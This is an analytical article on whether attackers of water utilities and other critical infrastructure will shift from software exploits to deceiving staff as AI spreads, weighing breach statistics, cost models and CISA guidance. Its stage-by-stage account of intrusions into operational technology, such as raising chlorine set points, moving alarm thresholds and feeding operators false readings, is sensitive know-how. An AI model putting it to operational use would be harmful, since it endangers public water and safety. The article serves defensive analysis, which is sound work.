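# Social engineering and technical attack on AI-enabled critical infrastructure: are people the weak link?

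## Critical infrastructure, its control systems and the people who run them

Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as electricity, water, transport, health care and communications. Computers control much of the equipment behind these services and people run the computers, so an attacker can target either to interrupt a service. A technical attack gains access or causes harm through a flaw, a weak setting or an exposed device, without deceiving anyone. Social engineering deceives or manipulates a person into doing something that helps the attacker. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects both, because attackers use it and infrastructure operators are building it into their work.

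According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the usual American definition still comes from a 2001 statute, which covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital" that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The federal government sorts them into sixteen sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industry, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government facilities, health care, information technology, nuclear power, transport, and water and wastewater. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, so federal policy often depends on their willingness to spend money and report break-ins. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended some of the arrangements through which companies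 and agencies had coordinated since 2006, and the administration wants the states to take on more of the work.

A failure in one sector can spread to others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives an example in its 2023 guide to industrial control security. A fault in the microwave links that a power company uses to monitor its grid could force a large generator offline, and the imbalance could grow into a blackout that stops refineries, pipelines and water treatment. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reported in August on a proposal, based on the same reasoning, to make AI its own sector with a federal agency leading its security. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind the proposal, argues that other sectors already depend on AI companies and data centres, according to *Report calls for AI sector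 to be designated critical infrastructure* (SC Media, 2026). Protecting the companies that make AI is a separate problem from protecting a water utility that uses it.

### One water plant, two networks

Water supply is a useful and current example of critical infrastructure. In late July 2026, attackers hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, though residents were not asked to change their drinking habits, according to ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026). Water systems also vary widely in size. *Cybersecurity for the Water and Wastewater Sector*, a NIST guide by Tang, Marron and colleagues (2026), counts 49,680 community water systems in the United States. More than half serve 500 people or fewer, while the 447 largest serve nearly half the population.

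Suppose a water plant supplies a mid-sized town. It has an office network of information technology (IT) for email, billing and payroll, and operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The Water Sector Cybersecurity Task Force (2025), convened by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), described utilities as relying heavily on both. According to *What is operational technology (OT)?* in the trade magazine WaterWorld, OT in such a plant starts pumps, opens valves, measures chlorine and acidity, feeds chemicals and holds the pressure in the pipes. Staff lose their email if the office network fails, but a tank may overflow or treatment may stop if OT fails. Engineers therefore put safety and continuous operation ahead of keeping data secret.

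Much of the physical work runs in loops. In chlorine dosing, for example, a sensor measures how much chlorine remains in the treated water and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the level the plant is aiming for, and sends a command to the dosing pump. The cycle then repeats. NIST says such cycles can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes, and some processes need a speed and regularity that people cannot reliably manage. In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), which EPA's *Assessing if a Water & Wastewater System has Operational Technology* (2024) describes as a small industrial computer with custom programming.

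The operator watches a display, or human-machine interface (HMI), which shows tank levels, alarms and past readings, and uses it to change set points instead of dosing the water by hand. Reservoirs and pumping stations may be miles away. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects their readings, perhaps every few seconds or every minute, shows them in the control room and carries commands back. A database called the historian stores past measurements. Engineers write the controllers' programs and load them from a computer called an engineering workstation.

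OT of this kind used to be separate from other networks and ran on specialised hardware. Much of it now runs on ordinary computers and operating systems. Utilities have connected it to office networks, because managers want production figures, and to outside networks, so that engineers can check distant pumps without driving to them. NIST recommends a buffer network between office and OT, so that no traffic passes directly between them, and separate logins for the two sides. A stricter design adds gateways that let data flow only one way. Remote access is a deliberate opening in these barriers. Utilities and other participants told Tang and colleagues that securing it was an immediate priority, and the team built three example designs in a laboratory.

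Some control systems are open to attack only because nobody secured them. EPA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) often find operators' displays on the open internet using publicly available search tools (EPA and CISA, 2024). Without further protection, a stranger can use these displays to read maps of the distribution system, event logs and security settings, and to make changes that disrupt water treatment. After the Minnesota attack knocked out industrial controllers, CISA told utilities to take that hardware off the internet (Stanciuc, 2026, *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack*). Disconnecting it helps, but EPA counts even an occasional connection to a computer as a source of risk.

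### The stages of an attack

The terms for how an intruder first gets in matter to any argument about weak links. Phishing is a deceptive message that asks the recipient to click, open or type something. Pretexting is deception through a live exchange, such as a call to a help desk, in which the attacker invents a situation. An exploit is a method or program that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. Credential abuse is logging in with a real user's stolen, guessed or bought password or session. It is hard to classify as an attack on people or on machines, since the password may have come from a deceived employee or a leaked database, and analysts dispute how to count such cases.

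Initial access is an attacker's first entry into an organisation's systems. According to Dragos' *OT Threat Landscape 2026*, which draws on the security company's own casework, most OT incidents begin in the systems around OT: remote-access services, login systems, and the firewalls and gateways that face the internet. At the town's water plant, a billing clerk might type a password into a fake login page, or a caller posing as a travelling engineer might talk the help desk into resetting a password. An attacker might also exploit a flaw in the remote-access gateway without contacting any staff. Some groups specialise in initial access. Dragos tracks one, which it calls SYLVANITE, that breaks in through such gateways and hands the access to another group.

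The intruder then moves from the first computer to others, looking for passwords, network diagrams and a route into OT. The speed of this spread depends heavily on how the utility has divided its networks. *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report*, from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, gives structure more weight than tools or staffing in explaining which intrusions stayed contained. Deception is still useful here, because a request from a colleague's real mailbox is more convincing than one from a stranger, and an engineer may well reply with the diagrams attached.

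To reach the controllers, the intruder will want access to the engineering workstation or an operator's display. Dragos has seen one group copy operational data from engineering workstations. Many controllers can stay in a "run" mode that blocks changes to their programs over the network. WaterWorld's *What recent cyberattacks reveal about securing water utility OT* discusses this precaution. An attacker with enough access can still alter set points and timers in this mode. To change the program itself, an attacker might try to persuade an engineer to switch the mode or load a doctored file. Operators and contractors log in while travelling, so one stolen password can get an attacker past several barriers at once. If an unprotected controller is on the internet, an attacker can skip the earlier stages and doesn't need to deceive anyone.

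The last stage is the physical effect. An attacker could raise the chlorine set point and move the alarm threshold so that no warning sounds. A less direct method, listed by NIST, is to send operators inaccurate information, either to hide a change or to prompt them to take a harmful action. If the display shows too little chlorine when the true level is normal, a conscientious operator will add more. So deception can be the last step in an attack that began with an exploit, as well as the first step, such as a phishing message, in an attack that is otherwise technical.

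Attackers can also interrupt a service without tampering with a controller. The SANS Institute reports that in many of the most disruptive incidents of 2025, attackers disabled the servers and login systems that operators need to monitor and control the process. A plant may then have to switch to manual control. According to WaterWorld, most of the utilities attacked in July 2026 did switch to manual control, and officials reported no contamination of drinking water.

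Staff also catch intrusions that the equipment misses. In 30 per cent of Dragos's response cases in 2025, the investigation started because someone noticed that something seemed wrong, without any alert. The company estimates that fewer than one OT network in ten has meaningful monitoring, but it sells such monitoring, so some caution is warranted.

### Who can be deceived, and into what

NIST recommends that the team responsible for OT security include IT staff, a control engineer, an operator, a security specialist, a manager and someone from physical security, and that it consult the vendor or integrator. Much the same people are useful to an attacker, who would give the help desk higher priority.

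| Person | Work at the plant | What a deceiver might obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | Watches displays, answers alarms, changes set points, takes over by hand | A harmful adjustment, or a real alarm that the operator dismisses |
| Control engineer | Programs controllers and keeps the diagrams | A changed program, or knowledge of how the process works |
| Help-desk staff | Reset passwords and register new login devices | A working login in someone else's name |
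| Contractor or integrator | Installs and repairs equipment, often remotely | Access to several utilities through one person |
| Supplier | Provides equipment, software and updates | A support channel or update that customers already trust |
| Manager | Approves payments, exceptions and emergency measures | An instruction that other staff will follow |

Some of these people work for outside firms. The SANS Institute describes engineering firms, integrators and equipment vendors as increasingly frequent targets, since one compromised supplier can give attackers access to dozens of operators. At a system serving a few hundred people, one employee may hold half the roles in the table and may have no colleague to ask whether a strange call is legitimate.

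### Where operators use AI

Infrastructure is AI-enabled if its operator uses AI to monitor, forecast, advise or act. This is separate from an attacker's use of AI to draft a phishing message, imitate a manager's voice or search programs for flaws. Attackers can send an AI-written message to a plant that has no AI, or use an old leaked password to break into one that uses AI extensively.

For the operator's side the main official document is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the work of nine agencies in seven countries. Its definition of an AI-enabled OT system is broad, covering any OT system or network with at least one AI component. Near the equipment, the examples are mostly predictive models that learn from measurements:

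- Some modern controllers run small, ready-trained models that detect odd readings on the spot or help keep a process in a safe state.
- Models that read SCADA data look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator.
- Models that work on the historian's records predict when a machine will need maintenance.
- Supervisory systems may include a model that recommends actions to the operator.

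Operators had used statistical models for forecasting for years before the current wave of AI, but equipment makers now build learned models into their devices, for instance to predict how a power grid's frequency will change. Large language models, which generate text in response to a request, and AI agents, which make decisions and start actions on their own, are used mostly in the office network and may work on data exported from OT. The agencies list agents under improving business workflows, and they also list AI that searches IT and OT data for threats. Their table mixes established uses with potential ones, so it shows where AI fits in a plant but gives little idea of how many plants have it.

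The document gives a fictional example of what a cautious purchase might look like, in which an operator wants 30 days' warning of generator failures and hopes to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. The risk in this case is that staff replace parts too early. An AI system that adjusts the process itself is more dangerous, because trouble can escalate before the operators notice it. The agencies therefore want operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

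Much of the remaining advice concerns connections, since an AI tool that needs plant data can become another route into the plant. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which OT pushes data out to the AI system without giving it standing access back in. Some devices with built-in AI need the internet to function, so buyers should ask whether the product can run on site and whether its AI features can be switched off. If the AI fails, the process should revert to conventional automation or manual control. None of this advice is binding, and current international AI standards mostly address office systems.

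The agencies also expect AI to affect the people who work with it. False alarms tire and distract operators. Long reliance on a model can weaken their ability to run equipment by hand and encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An attacker who manipulates the AI's advice could exploit this bias. A human in the loop is weak protection if the AI is that person's only source of information. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against separate evidence, such as temperature and vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses.

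## The argument that attackers will turn from systems to people

Many security writers expect AI to push attackers away from software and towards the people who run it. They reason that software makers will use AI to find and repair flaws, making break-ins harder, while attackers will use it to write convincing messages and imitate voices, making deception easier. An attacker could then take control of a water utility's well-defended machines by deceiving someone at the utility over the phone.

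In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) imagines networks in which AI agents continuously scan all software and repair the flaws they find. Even then, he expects attackers to go after "the non-software parts of the system, such as the users", by deceiving them or stealing their passwords. He adds that deepfakes (synthetic audio, video or images that imitate a real person) have already made deception easier.

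Companies that sell protection against social engineering are more certain. Dune Security's *Social Engineering Is About to Be the Only Game in Town* says that "the technical attack surface is collapsing" and that attackers will "pivot to whatever still pays". Doppel's *The Technical Wall and the Human Door* (2026) describes social engineering as "the attack path that remains when everything else gets harder". Dune sells software that scores the risk each employee poses, and Doppel sells protection against impersonation, so both gain if readers believe them. Shakeel's *When humans are the weak link in critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2023) had already applied the idea to control systems. In its example, a caller posing as a safety inspector claims to need immediate access to a control system because of some danger, and a helpful employee grants it.

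The full argument needs four premises:

1. Attackers take the route with the best return.
2. Technical attack is getting dearer.
3. AI makes deception cheaper or more effective.
4. Deceiving a person is enough to disrupt infrastructure.

### How the premises fit infrastructure

Security Boulevard's *The Arms Race is Already Over* (2026) says attackers "are not ideological. They are economic." That describes a ransomware gang, but not a government that wants to cause a blackout during a crisis, or someone who breaks in for the thrill. Kevin Mitnick, who had spent almost five years in jail for stealing code from companies including Motorola and Nokia, told a US Senate committee that he never made any money from hacking and did no cost-benefit analysis (*the testimony of an ex-hacker*, 2000). It is safer to assume only that attackers, whatever they want, have limited time and will tend to prefer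 the easier way of getting it. Arctic Wolf's *Beyond the Bug* likewise says only that attackers will choose social engineering if it gives faster results than technical exploitation.

For infrastructure, the argument's most doubtful claim is that technical attacks are getting more expensive. A Security Boulevard article cites Anthropic's announcement that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Defenders can patch such flaws, but the article says that attackers can build an exploit for a new one within 48 hours, while companies take much longer to test and install a patch. If so, exploits are getting cheaper, at least while patches lag, and attackers have no reason to switch to targeting people unless deception gets even cheaper. Schneier, in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, likewise expects AI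 to reduce the skill, cost and time needed to find and exploit flaws.

Schneier's doubts are strongest about industrial equipment. He lists power grids, refineries, pipelines and chemical plants among the places that run old software, and expects attackers to concentrate on old software if defenders can find its flaws but can't reliably fix them. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *April 2026 Archives*, think the defence will probably win in the end, especially in phones, browsers and other systems that are easy to patch. But they don't expect all electrical transformers and other connected devices to be repaired in time, and they foresee perhaps a few years of constant hacks. In a plant that has twenty-year-old controllers and cannot stop for maintenance, computers may be harder to patch than humans, contrary to the common slogan repeated in TechRadar's *How AI is supercharging social engineering*.

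The premise that deception is getting cheaper is better supported, though it applies to some kinds of deception more than others. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, sorts attacks by how their costs grow. An attack is scalable if reaching twice as many targets costs much less than twice as much. Mass phishing is scalable, since a second million emails cost very little. Spear phishing, which is tailored to its recipient, is not, because every target takes research. Long telephone deceptions don't scale well either. AI should therefore save attackers the most where labour was the main expense, and little in mass phishing, which was already nearly free. JPMorganChase's *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* (2026) describes such a change in voice phishing, or social engineering by telephone, which it says AI is making more persuasive and easier to scale.

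Other costs may hardly change. One that Herley counts is the expense of turning access into money, which was the bottleneck in bank fraud. Thieves could steal passwords easily, but they needed accomplices to pass the money on, and each accomplice could be used for only one or two transfers.

Infrastructure also has a bottleneck between deceiving a person and disrupting the service. A billing clerk's password opens the office network, but the intruder still has to reach OT, or at least the servers that the operators depend on. If, to use invented figures, a caller has a 40 per cent chance of obtaining a login, and a login gives a 25 per cent chance of interrupting the water supply, the whole attack has a 10 per cent chance of success. A perfect impersonation would raise that only to 25 per cent, because a more convincing voice doesn't help the intruder past the barriers inside the plant. The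 premise that deceiving a person is enough holds best where that person can do the damage directly, as a control-room operator can, or can open the way to it, as the help desk can by resetting an engineer's remote login.

### Expected return on each route

A simple formula brings the premises together. For either route:

expected return = chance of success × value − cost

Herley applies the same test to criminals. Their average gain, counting failed attempts, must exceed their costs, including the cost of finding victims. Attackers have a reason to turn towards people only if the return on deception rises relative to the return on technical attack.

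Suppose a gang wants a $500,000 ransom from the town's water plant. Deception works 10 per cent of the time and technical attack 12 per cent, and an attempt of either kind costs $40,000. These figures are invented, and anyone using the formula to forecast would first have to replace them with measured ones.

| Case | Cost of deception | Return on deception | Cost of technical attack | Return on technical attack | Better route |
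|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $40,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | Technical, by $10,000 |
| Only deception gets cheaper | $20,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | Deception, by $10,000 |
| Both get cheaper equally | $20,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | Technical, by $10,000 |
| Technical attack gets cheaper faster | $20,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | Technical, by $20,000 |

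Deception costs half as much as before in every case below the starting point, but it becomes the better route for attackers in only one of them. So even if an operator knew that AI had halved the cost of a phishing campaign, they could not tell from that alone whether attackers would shift towards people.

When deception and technical attack get cheaper equally, the number of attacks still rises. Suppose a smaller plant could pay only $300,000. At the original costs, the gang would lose an average of $10,000 on each attempt at deception and $4,000 on each technical attempt, so it leaves the plant alone. Once both costs halve, deception earns $10,000 and technical attack $16,000. Attackers differ in their skills, so a gang of good talkers who can't write exploits now has a reason to phone the smaller plant, and a gang with the opposite skills has a reason to break in. A gang that can do both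 has no reason to switch, because the difference between the two routes is still $6,000. Staff at the plant would get more suspicious calls and might well conclude that attackers had turned to people, even if break-in attempts at the firewall were rising just as fast. The mix of attacks could still change, for example if the newcomers included far more talkers than programmers, but the fall in costs wouldn't have caused any existing attacker to switch routes.

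The two costs in this example start out equal, so equal percentage cuts are also equal dollar cuts. If a technical attack had cost $80,000 and deception $40,000, halving both would save $40,000 on the technical attack and only $20,000 on the deception. Equal percentage cuts would then shift the balance towards technical attacks.

AI can also raise the chance of success. If better impersonation raised the success rate from 10 to 14 per cent, the gang would gain $20,000 per attempt on average, as much as it gains from halving the cost. Against an operator able to pay $5 million, the same improvement would be worth $200,000, far more than any saving on the attempt. Persuasiveness therefore matters more in attacks on large operators, while low cost matters more in attacks on the thousands of small water systems.

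Herley's test covers only attackers who want money. A government planning sabotage may value success so highly that cost hardly matters, and would choose whichever route is more likely to work and stay hidden. It could already afford to pay people to research an engineer for months, so cheap deception makes less difference to a government than to a criminal gang.

The two routes may also reinforce each other, although the formula treats them as alternatives. Doppel expects attackers to use flaws that AI discovers as material for deception, for example by sending a utility a fake urgent notice from a vendor while it is rushing to install a real fix. In that case, easier discovery of flaws would also make deception more effective.

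Defenders respond too. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, an economic analysis by Varian, models a contest in which a system's chance of working depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. A unit of effort costs the defender c and the attacker d. The defender gains v if the system works, and the attacker gains w if it fails. If c/v is smaller than d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter further attacks. If c/v is larger, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. A fall in the cost of attack can therefore make no difference until d/w drops below c/v, and then make a large one. With c/v at 0.2, a fall in d/w from 0.6 to 0.3 leaves the attacker out, but a further fall to 0.15 brings the attacker in.

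### "The weakest link"

The idea that people are the weak point in security is much older than the current wave of AI. Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, observed that hackers seemed to pay more attention to "the human link in the security chain" than designers did. Three months later, Mitnick told the senators that companies wasted millions on firewalls and encryption, because these measures did not address "the weakest link in the security chain", the people who use and run the computers. He described calling Motorola on his walk home from work and, within about 20 minutes, persuading someone there to send him the source code for one of its mobile phones.

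Senator Joseph Lieberman then asked whether most hacking was done this way. Mitnick thought not. He said most hackers used software flaws because anyone with a computer and a modem could download ready-made exploits. So even the best-known advocate of the weakest-link view described attackers as choosing the easiest method available to them, which was the telephone for a gifted talker and free exploits for most others.

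In October 2000, Schneier wrote in *The Third Wave of Network Attacks* that "only amateurs attack machines; professionals target people." His main example was a forged press release about the company Emulex, which cut its share price from $113 to $43 before the hoax was exposed. He predicted that attacks on the way people interpret information would soon be more serious than attacks on software, and he wondered whether false inputs could also fool the computers that control industrial processes. By 2009, Herley could repeat the phrase as received wisdom in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, before arguing against the usual remedy. Heasley, in *Why People, Not Systems, Are Becoming the Weakest Link in AI Attacks*, now writes that AI is speeding up the shift to people. Repeating the forecast for a quarter of a century adds little support to it. If most attackers had already turned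 to people by 2000, AI didn't cause the change, and if they hadn't, some confident predictions were at least premature.

Varian defines "weakest link" precisely, building on 1983 work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer. Suppose two people put efforts x₁ and x₂ into protecting a shared system. Security might depend on total effort, x₁ + x₂, as when builders add to the strength of one city wall. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the smaller effort, min(x₁, x₂), as when the enemy climbs the wall at its lowest point. In the case Varian calls "best shot", it depends on the larger effort, max(x₁, x₂), as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

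In the weakest-link case, the person with the least to gain from security, relative to the burden of being careful, sets the level of security for everyone, and the others have no reason to do more. Adding people makes security worse, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds being careful very burdensome. If everyone were identical, the number of people would make no difference.

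A utility fits this description if any one of 200 employees can let an intruder in, but management controls much of that risk. If two employees must approve every change to an engineer's login, a caller has to fool both, and security depends more on the careful one, as in the best-shot case. Varian's analysis suggests that the second approver may approve a change without checking it, because in the best-shot case only one person makes an effort and the other relies on it.

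Attackers also have to find the weakest link before they can exploit it. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft Research report, points out that most internet users come to no harm in a given year, which is hard to explain if every weak link gets exploited. It argues that an attacker who targets everyone at once faces the sum of all users' efforts to protect themselves. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

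Herley's 2016 paper quantifies the search for worthwhile targets. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to make a profit, the attacker must find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest. If AI made attempts so cheap that one success in 200 was enough, the trait would need to be only 50 times as common. Dune describes AI agents that research thousands of people and rank them by how easy they would be to manipulate, which would also help with the search. AI might therefore expose weak links that used to be too expensive to find. This matters less for an attacker who has already chosen a particular water plant, since the search then covers only its staff and contractors.

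Some writers reject the comparison of security to a chain. According to *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, properly designed secure systems have strength to spare, as planes and bridges do, so the failure of one part should not bring down the whole. By that standard, a utility is poorly designed if an attacker can shut it down by deceiving one clerk.

### Bad design and human openings

Adams and Sasse made the best-known case against blaming users. They collected 139 responses to a questionnaire about passwords, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction firm. Half of the respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. One employee said he had to because the company made him change his password every month. Others chose simple passwords for the same reason, so a rule meant to improve security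 was weakening it. At the construction firm, where the threats were obvious, staff took excellent care of their own passwords. The study is small, relies on self-reports, and did not measure how anyone would handle a deceptive call, but it is still good evidence that apparent carelessness can be a response to unworkable rules. Sasse, Weirich and Brostoff (2001), in *Transforming the "weakest link"*, concluded that blaming users would not make systems more secure and that designers should deal with the causes of the behaviour.

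Herley (2009) goes further and argues that users are often right to ignore security advice. Suppose an attack hits 1 per cent of users each year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, so any precaution that takes more than about one second a day wastes more time than the attack does. Adams and Sasse wanted departments to explain the threats to users, but Herley thinks the security community needs educating instead, because following its advice takes more effort than it is worth.

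This reasoning needs adjusting for a control room, because many of Herley's examples concern bank customers, whose banks refunded most losses, whereas a deceived engineer could cut off a town's water. Care matters far more there, but the incentive problem remains and may be worse. The employee who answers the phone loses time and annoys colleagues by checking, while most of the harm from not checking would fall on the public. A utility that wants its staff to check has to give them time.

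Research on accidents supports a similar view of responsibility. The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it, and argued that accidents happen when the holes line up. The person at the controls may make the last mistake, but designers and managers have usually made some of the holes long before. Talk of human weakness can hide their part in the accident. Shakeel attributes two incidents, one at the Oldsmar water plant in 2021, to "simple human mistakes", and lists shared passwords, outdated software and missing firewalls. Management usually makes the decisions about software and firewalls, and an operator watching the display may have had no say.

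These criticisms are mainly about blame and do not refute the forecast. An attacker can exploit a bad procedure by deceiving someone. Suppose the water plant's IT staff regularly call employees and ask for their passwords to install updates. An attacker who makes the same call is deceiving a person and exploiting a design fault at the same time, so there is no point arguing over which let the attacker in.

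Mitnick's written testimony describes how he logged in to Motorola's network, which was protected by a device whose code changed every 60 seconds. Whenever he needed the current code, he rang the operations centre and staff told him. He also needed an engineer's password. The engineer resisted strongly until Mitnick posed as a colleague and falsely claimed to be looking at a form with the password written on it. The engineer was suspicious, as training would have taught him to be, but apparently had no reliable way to check who was calling. Mitnick recommended more training, but he also told the senators that "verification mechanisms are the weak link in information security". The employees' helpfulness would have been much less useful to him if the operations centre had refused to give out codes by telephone.

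## How often attacks begin with a deceived person and how often with a software flaw

If attackers were already turning from systems to people, deception should account for a growing share of successful break-ins. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) allows a rough check. It summarises the telecommunications company's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, which covers more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025 and draws on cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensics firms. Leaving aside breaches that employees caused by mistake or misconduct, exploits were the first step in 31 per cent, more than phishing (16 per cent) and pretexting (6 per cent) combined. Credential abuse accounted for another 13 per cent, and about a third of the breaches fall outside these four categories.

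The trend also runs against Dune and Doppel's forecast. The full version of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) puts exploits at only 20 per cent a year earlier and phishing at 16 per cent in both years. On its website, Verizon concludes that hackers are "shifting their focus from tricking people to exploiting systems". That conclusion goes too far, since phishing did not decline. Credential abuse fell from 22 to 13 per cent, but partly because Verizon changed how it counts.

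This year Verizon added pretexting to its list of first steps. Suppose a caller persuades the water plant's help desk to reset an engineer's password and then logs in with it. Under the old list, the first step Verizon could record was the login, so the case counted as credential abuse. It now counts as pretexting. Verizon says credential abuse would have stood at 16 per cent without the new category, so the change in classification accounts for three of the nine percentage points it lost. Pretexting's share of all breaches was roughly the same as the year before, although more attackers used it to start ransomware and extortion attacks.

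The rise in exploits also needs some caution, because for this edition Verizon collected more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns and from the activity of ransomware gangs, and a single flaw in widely used software can produce many victims. In 2025 one gang used a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package of business software, to break into more than 100 organisations. These count as more than 100 breaches by exploit, although the gang chose its method only once. To add as many breaches by telephone, a gang would have had to deceive a help desk at each organisation.

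Breach counts also leave out failed attempts. Suppose attackers send tailored phishing messages to 1,000 utilities and succeed at one in 100, and try exploits against 100 utilities and succeed at one in ten. Each method produces ten breaches, although phishing was tried ten times as often. There is some evidence of a gap like this. Verizon analysed the activity of 793 malicious users that the AI company Anthropic had taken action against. When these users sought the AI's help with gaining entry, 44 per cent of the methods involved phishing and 32 per cent involved exploits. Yet phishing's share of breaches has barely changed in several years, and Verizon suggests that better-written messages may not have raised the success rate against organisations.

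### How 62 per cent and 31 per cent can both be true

Verizon also finds a "human element" in 62 per cent of breaches, up from 60 per cent. This figure includes any breach in which a person's action played a part at any stage, through error, deception or misused credentials. The 31 per cent covers only how an attack started, so either figure alone could mislead readers about whether people or software are the main way in.

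One breach can therefore count towards both. Suppose an intruder exploits a flaw in the water plant's remote-access gateway, finds an engineer's password in a file and uses it to log in to the historian. The first step is an exploit, and the stolen password puts the breach in the human element as well. The two figures would be consistent even without such overlaps, since 31 and 62 add up to less than 100. They also have slightly different bases. If a billing clerk emails customers' records to the wrong address, the breach counts in the human element but not among the first steps, because nobody attacked.

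The 62 per cent figure is a poor measure of deception because it covers all breaches with a human element. According to Verizon, attackers deceived or manipulated someone in 21 per cent of all breaches, about a third of that figure. Errors are the main pattern in nearly 9 per cent. Much of the rest of the 62 per cent must involve stolen or guessed passwords, because credential abuse appears at some stage in 39 per cent of attacks. Some of those passwords will have come from untraced phishing, so deception's real share is probably higher than a third, but nobody can say by how much.

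The same figures roughly indicate when attackers use each method. Phishing and pretexting make up 22 per cent of first steps, or about 4,400 breaches, and deception at any stage appears in about 4,750. So where investigators found deception, it usually came at the start. Credential abuse often comes later, since it is the first step in 13 per cent of attacks but appears at some stage in three times as many. A utility that protects its logins would therefore also hinder many intruders who came in through a software flaw.

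### What two incident-response firms see

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for clients, reports a similar share for exploits. They were the way in for 32 per cent of intrusions in its 2025 cases, and the most common one for the sixth year running (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Voice phishing came second with 11 per cent. In another 10 per cent, the attackers used access from an earlier break-in, often by a different group. Email phishing accounted for 6 per cent, down from 14 per cent in 2024 (Mandiant, 2026, *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition*).

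Kutscher attributes the fall in email phishing to better automatic filters, and says attackers turned to live conversation instead. Some groups call IT help desks to get around multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and reach the online services where companies keep their data. Calls can't reach as many people as mass email, so attackers presumably make them because email no longer works as well. That fits the premise that attackers take the route with the best return, but here they have moved from one kind of deception to another. Even together, email and voice phishing come to 17 per cent, about half the share of exploits.

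Writing for Mandiant, Kutscher reports that attackers used AI in 2025 but does not consider that year's breaches a direct result of it. He attributes most of them to basic human and systemic failures.

Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, publishes figures every quarter, and these change much faster.

| Quarter | Exploits of internet-facing software | Phishing |
|---|---|---|
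| April to June 2025 | Under 10% | Most common |
| July to September 2025 | Over 60% | Behind exploits |
| October to December 2025 | Nearly 40% | Second |
| January to March 2026 | 18% | 35% |
| April to June 2026 | Behind phishing | Over half |

Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q3 2025* (2025) attributes most of the jump that summer to ToolShell, a chain of attacks on Microsoft's SharePoint servers that used flaws disclosed in July. *IR Trends Q4 2025* reports that the exploits in the last quarter included attacks on Oracle's business suite. The share fell again in early 2026, which Cisco Talos credits to emergency patches and better detection of ToolShell. *IR Trends Q2 2026* (2026) reports that many phishing attacks in the second quarter got past MFA, for example by relaying the victim's login through a fake site and stealing the session.

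This is some of the best evidence that attackers choose the methods that gain them the most for their effort. Many used an easy technical route when it opened, and its share shrank once defenders closed it. The figures don't show whether the same people then switched to phishing. Those who had exploited SharePoint may have had fewer targets, which would raise phishing's share even if nobody sent an extra message. Either way, a lead for deception in one quarter is weak evidence of a lasting shift, because a new flaw in popular software could reverse it within weeks.

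The samples are also small. For the first quarter of 2026, Cisco Talos estimates that it saw phishing five times, logins with valid accounts four times and exploits three times. If one of the five phishing cases had been an exploit, the three methods would have tied. The later figure of over half is a bigger lead and the most recent evidence for the forecast. But it covers three months at one firm, and only the cases in which investigators could establish how the attackers got in.

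### Utilities, health care and transport

Health care is the only one of these sectors for which Verizon breaks down how breaches start. Exploits began 20 per cent of the sector's 1,438 breaches, phishing 14 per cent and credential abuse 11 per cent. Exploits led phishing by six points, compared with 15 points across all industries. Staff mistakes, such as sending records to the wrong person, have been among health care's three most common patterns in every edition of the report since 2014. These mistakes help explain why hospital staff can be a serious source of breaches even when nobody has deceived them.

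Health care was the most targeted industry in Cisco Talos's cases from the second quarter of 2026, accounting for 17 per cent. Most of these organisations directly support clinical work or diagnosis, and Talos notes that they can tolerate very little downtime. By the earlier formula, a victim that must keep operating is worth more to an extortionist, however the attacker gets in.

For utilities and transport, Verizon reports motives and broad patterns of attack, but not how the attacks began. Espionage was a motive in 71 per cent of the 597 breaches at utilities and money in 36 per cent, with some attackers having both. In transport, money was a motive in 89 per cent of 652 breaches and espionage in 15 per cent. A calculation based on ransoms therefore suits transport companies much better than utilities, where intruders took secrets in 68 per cent of breaches.

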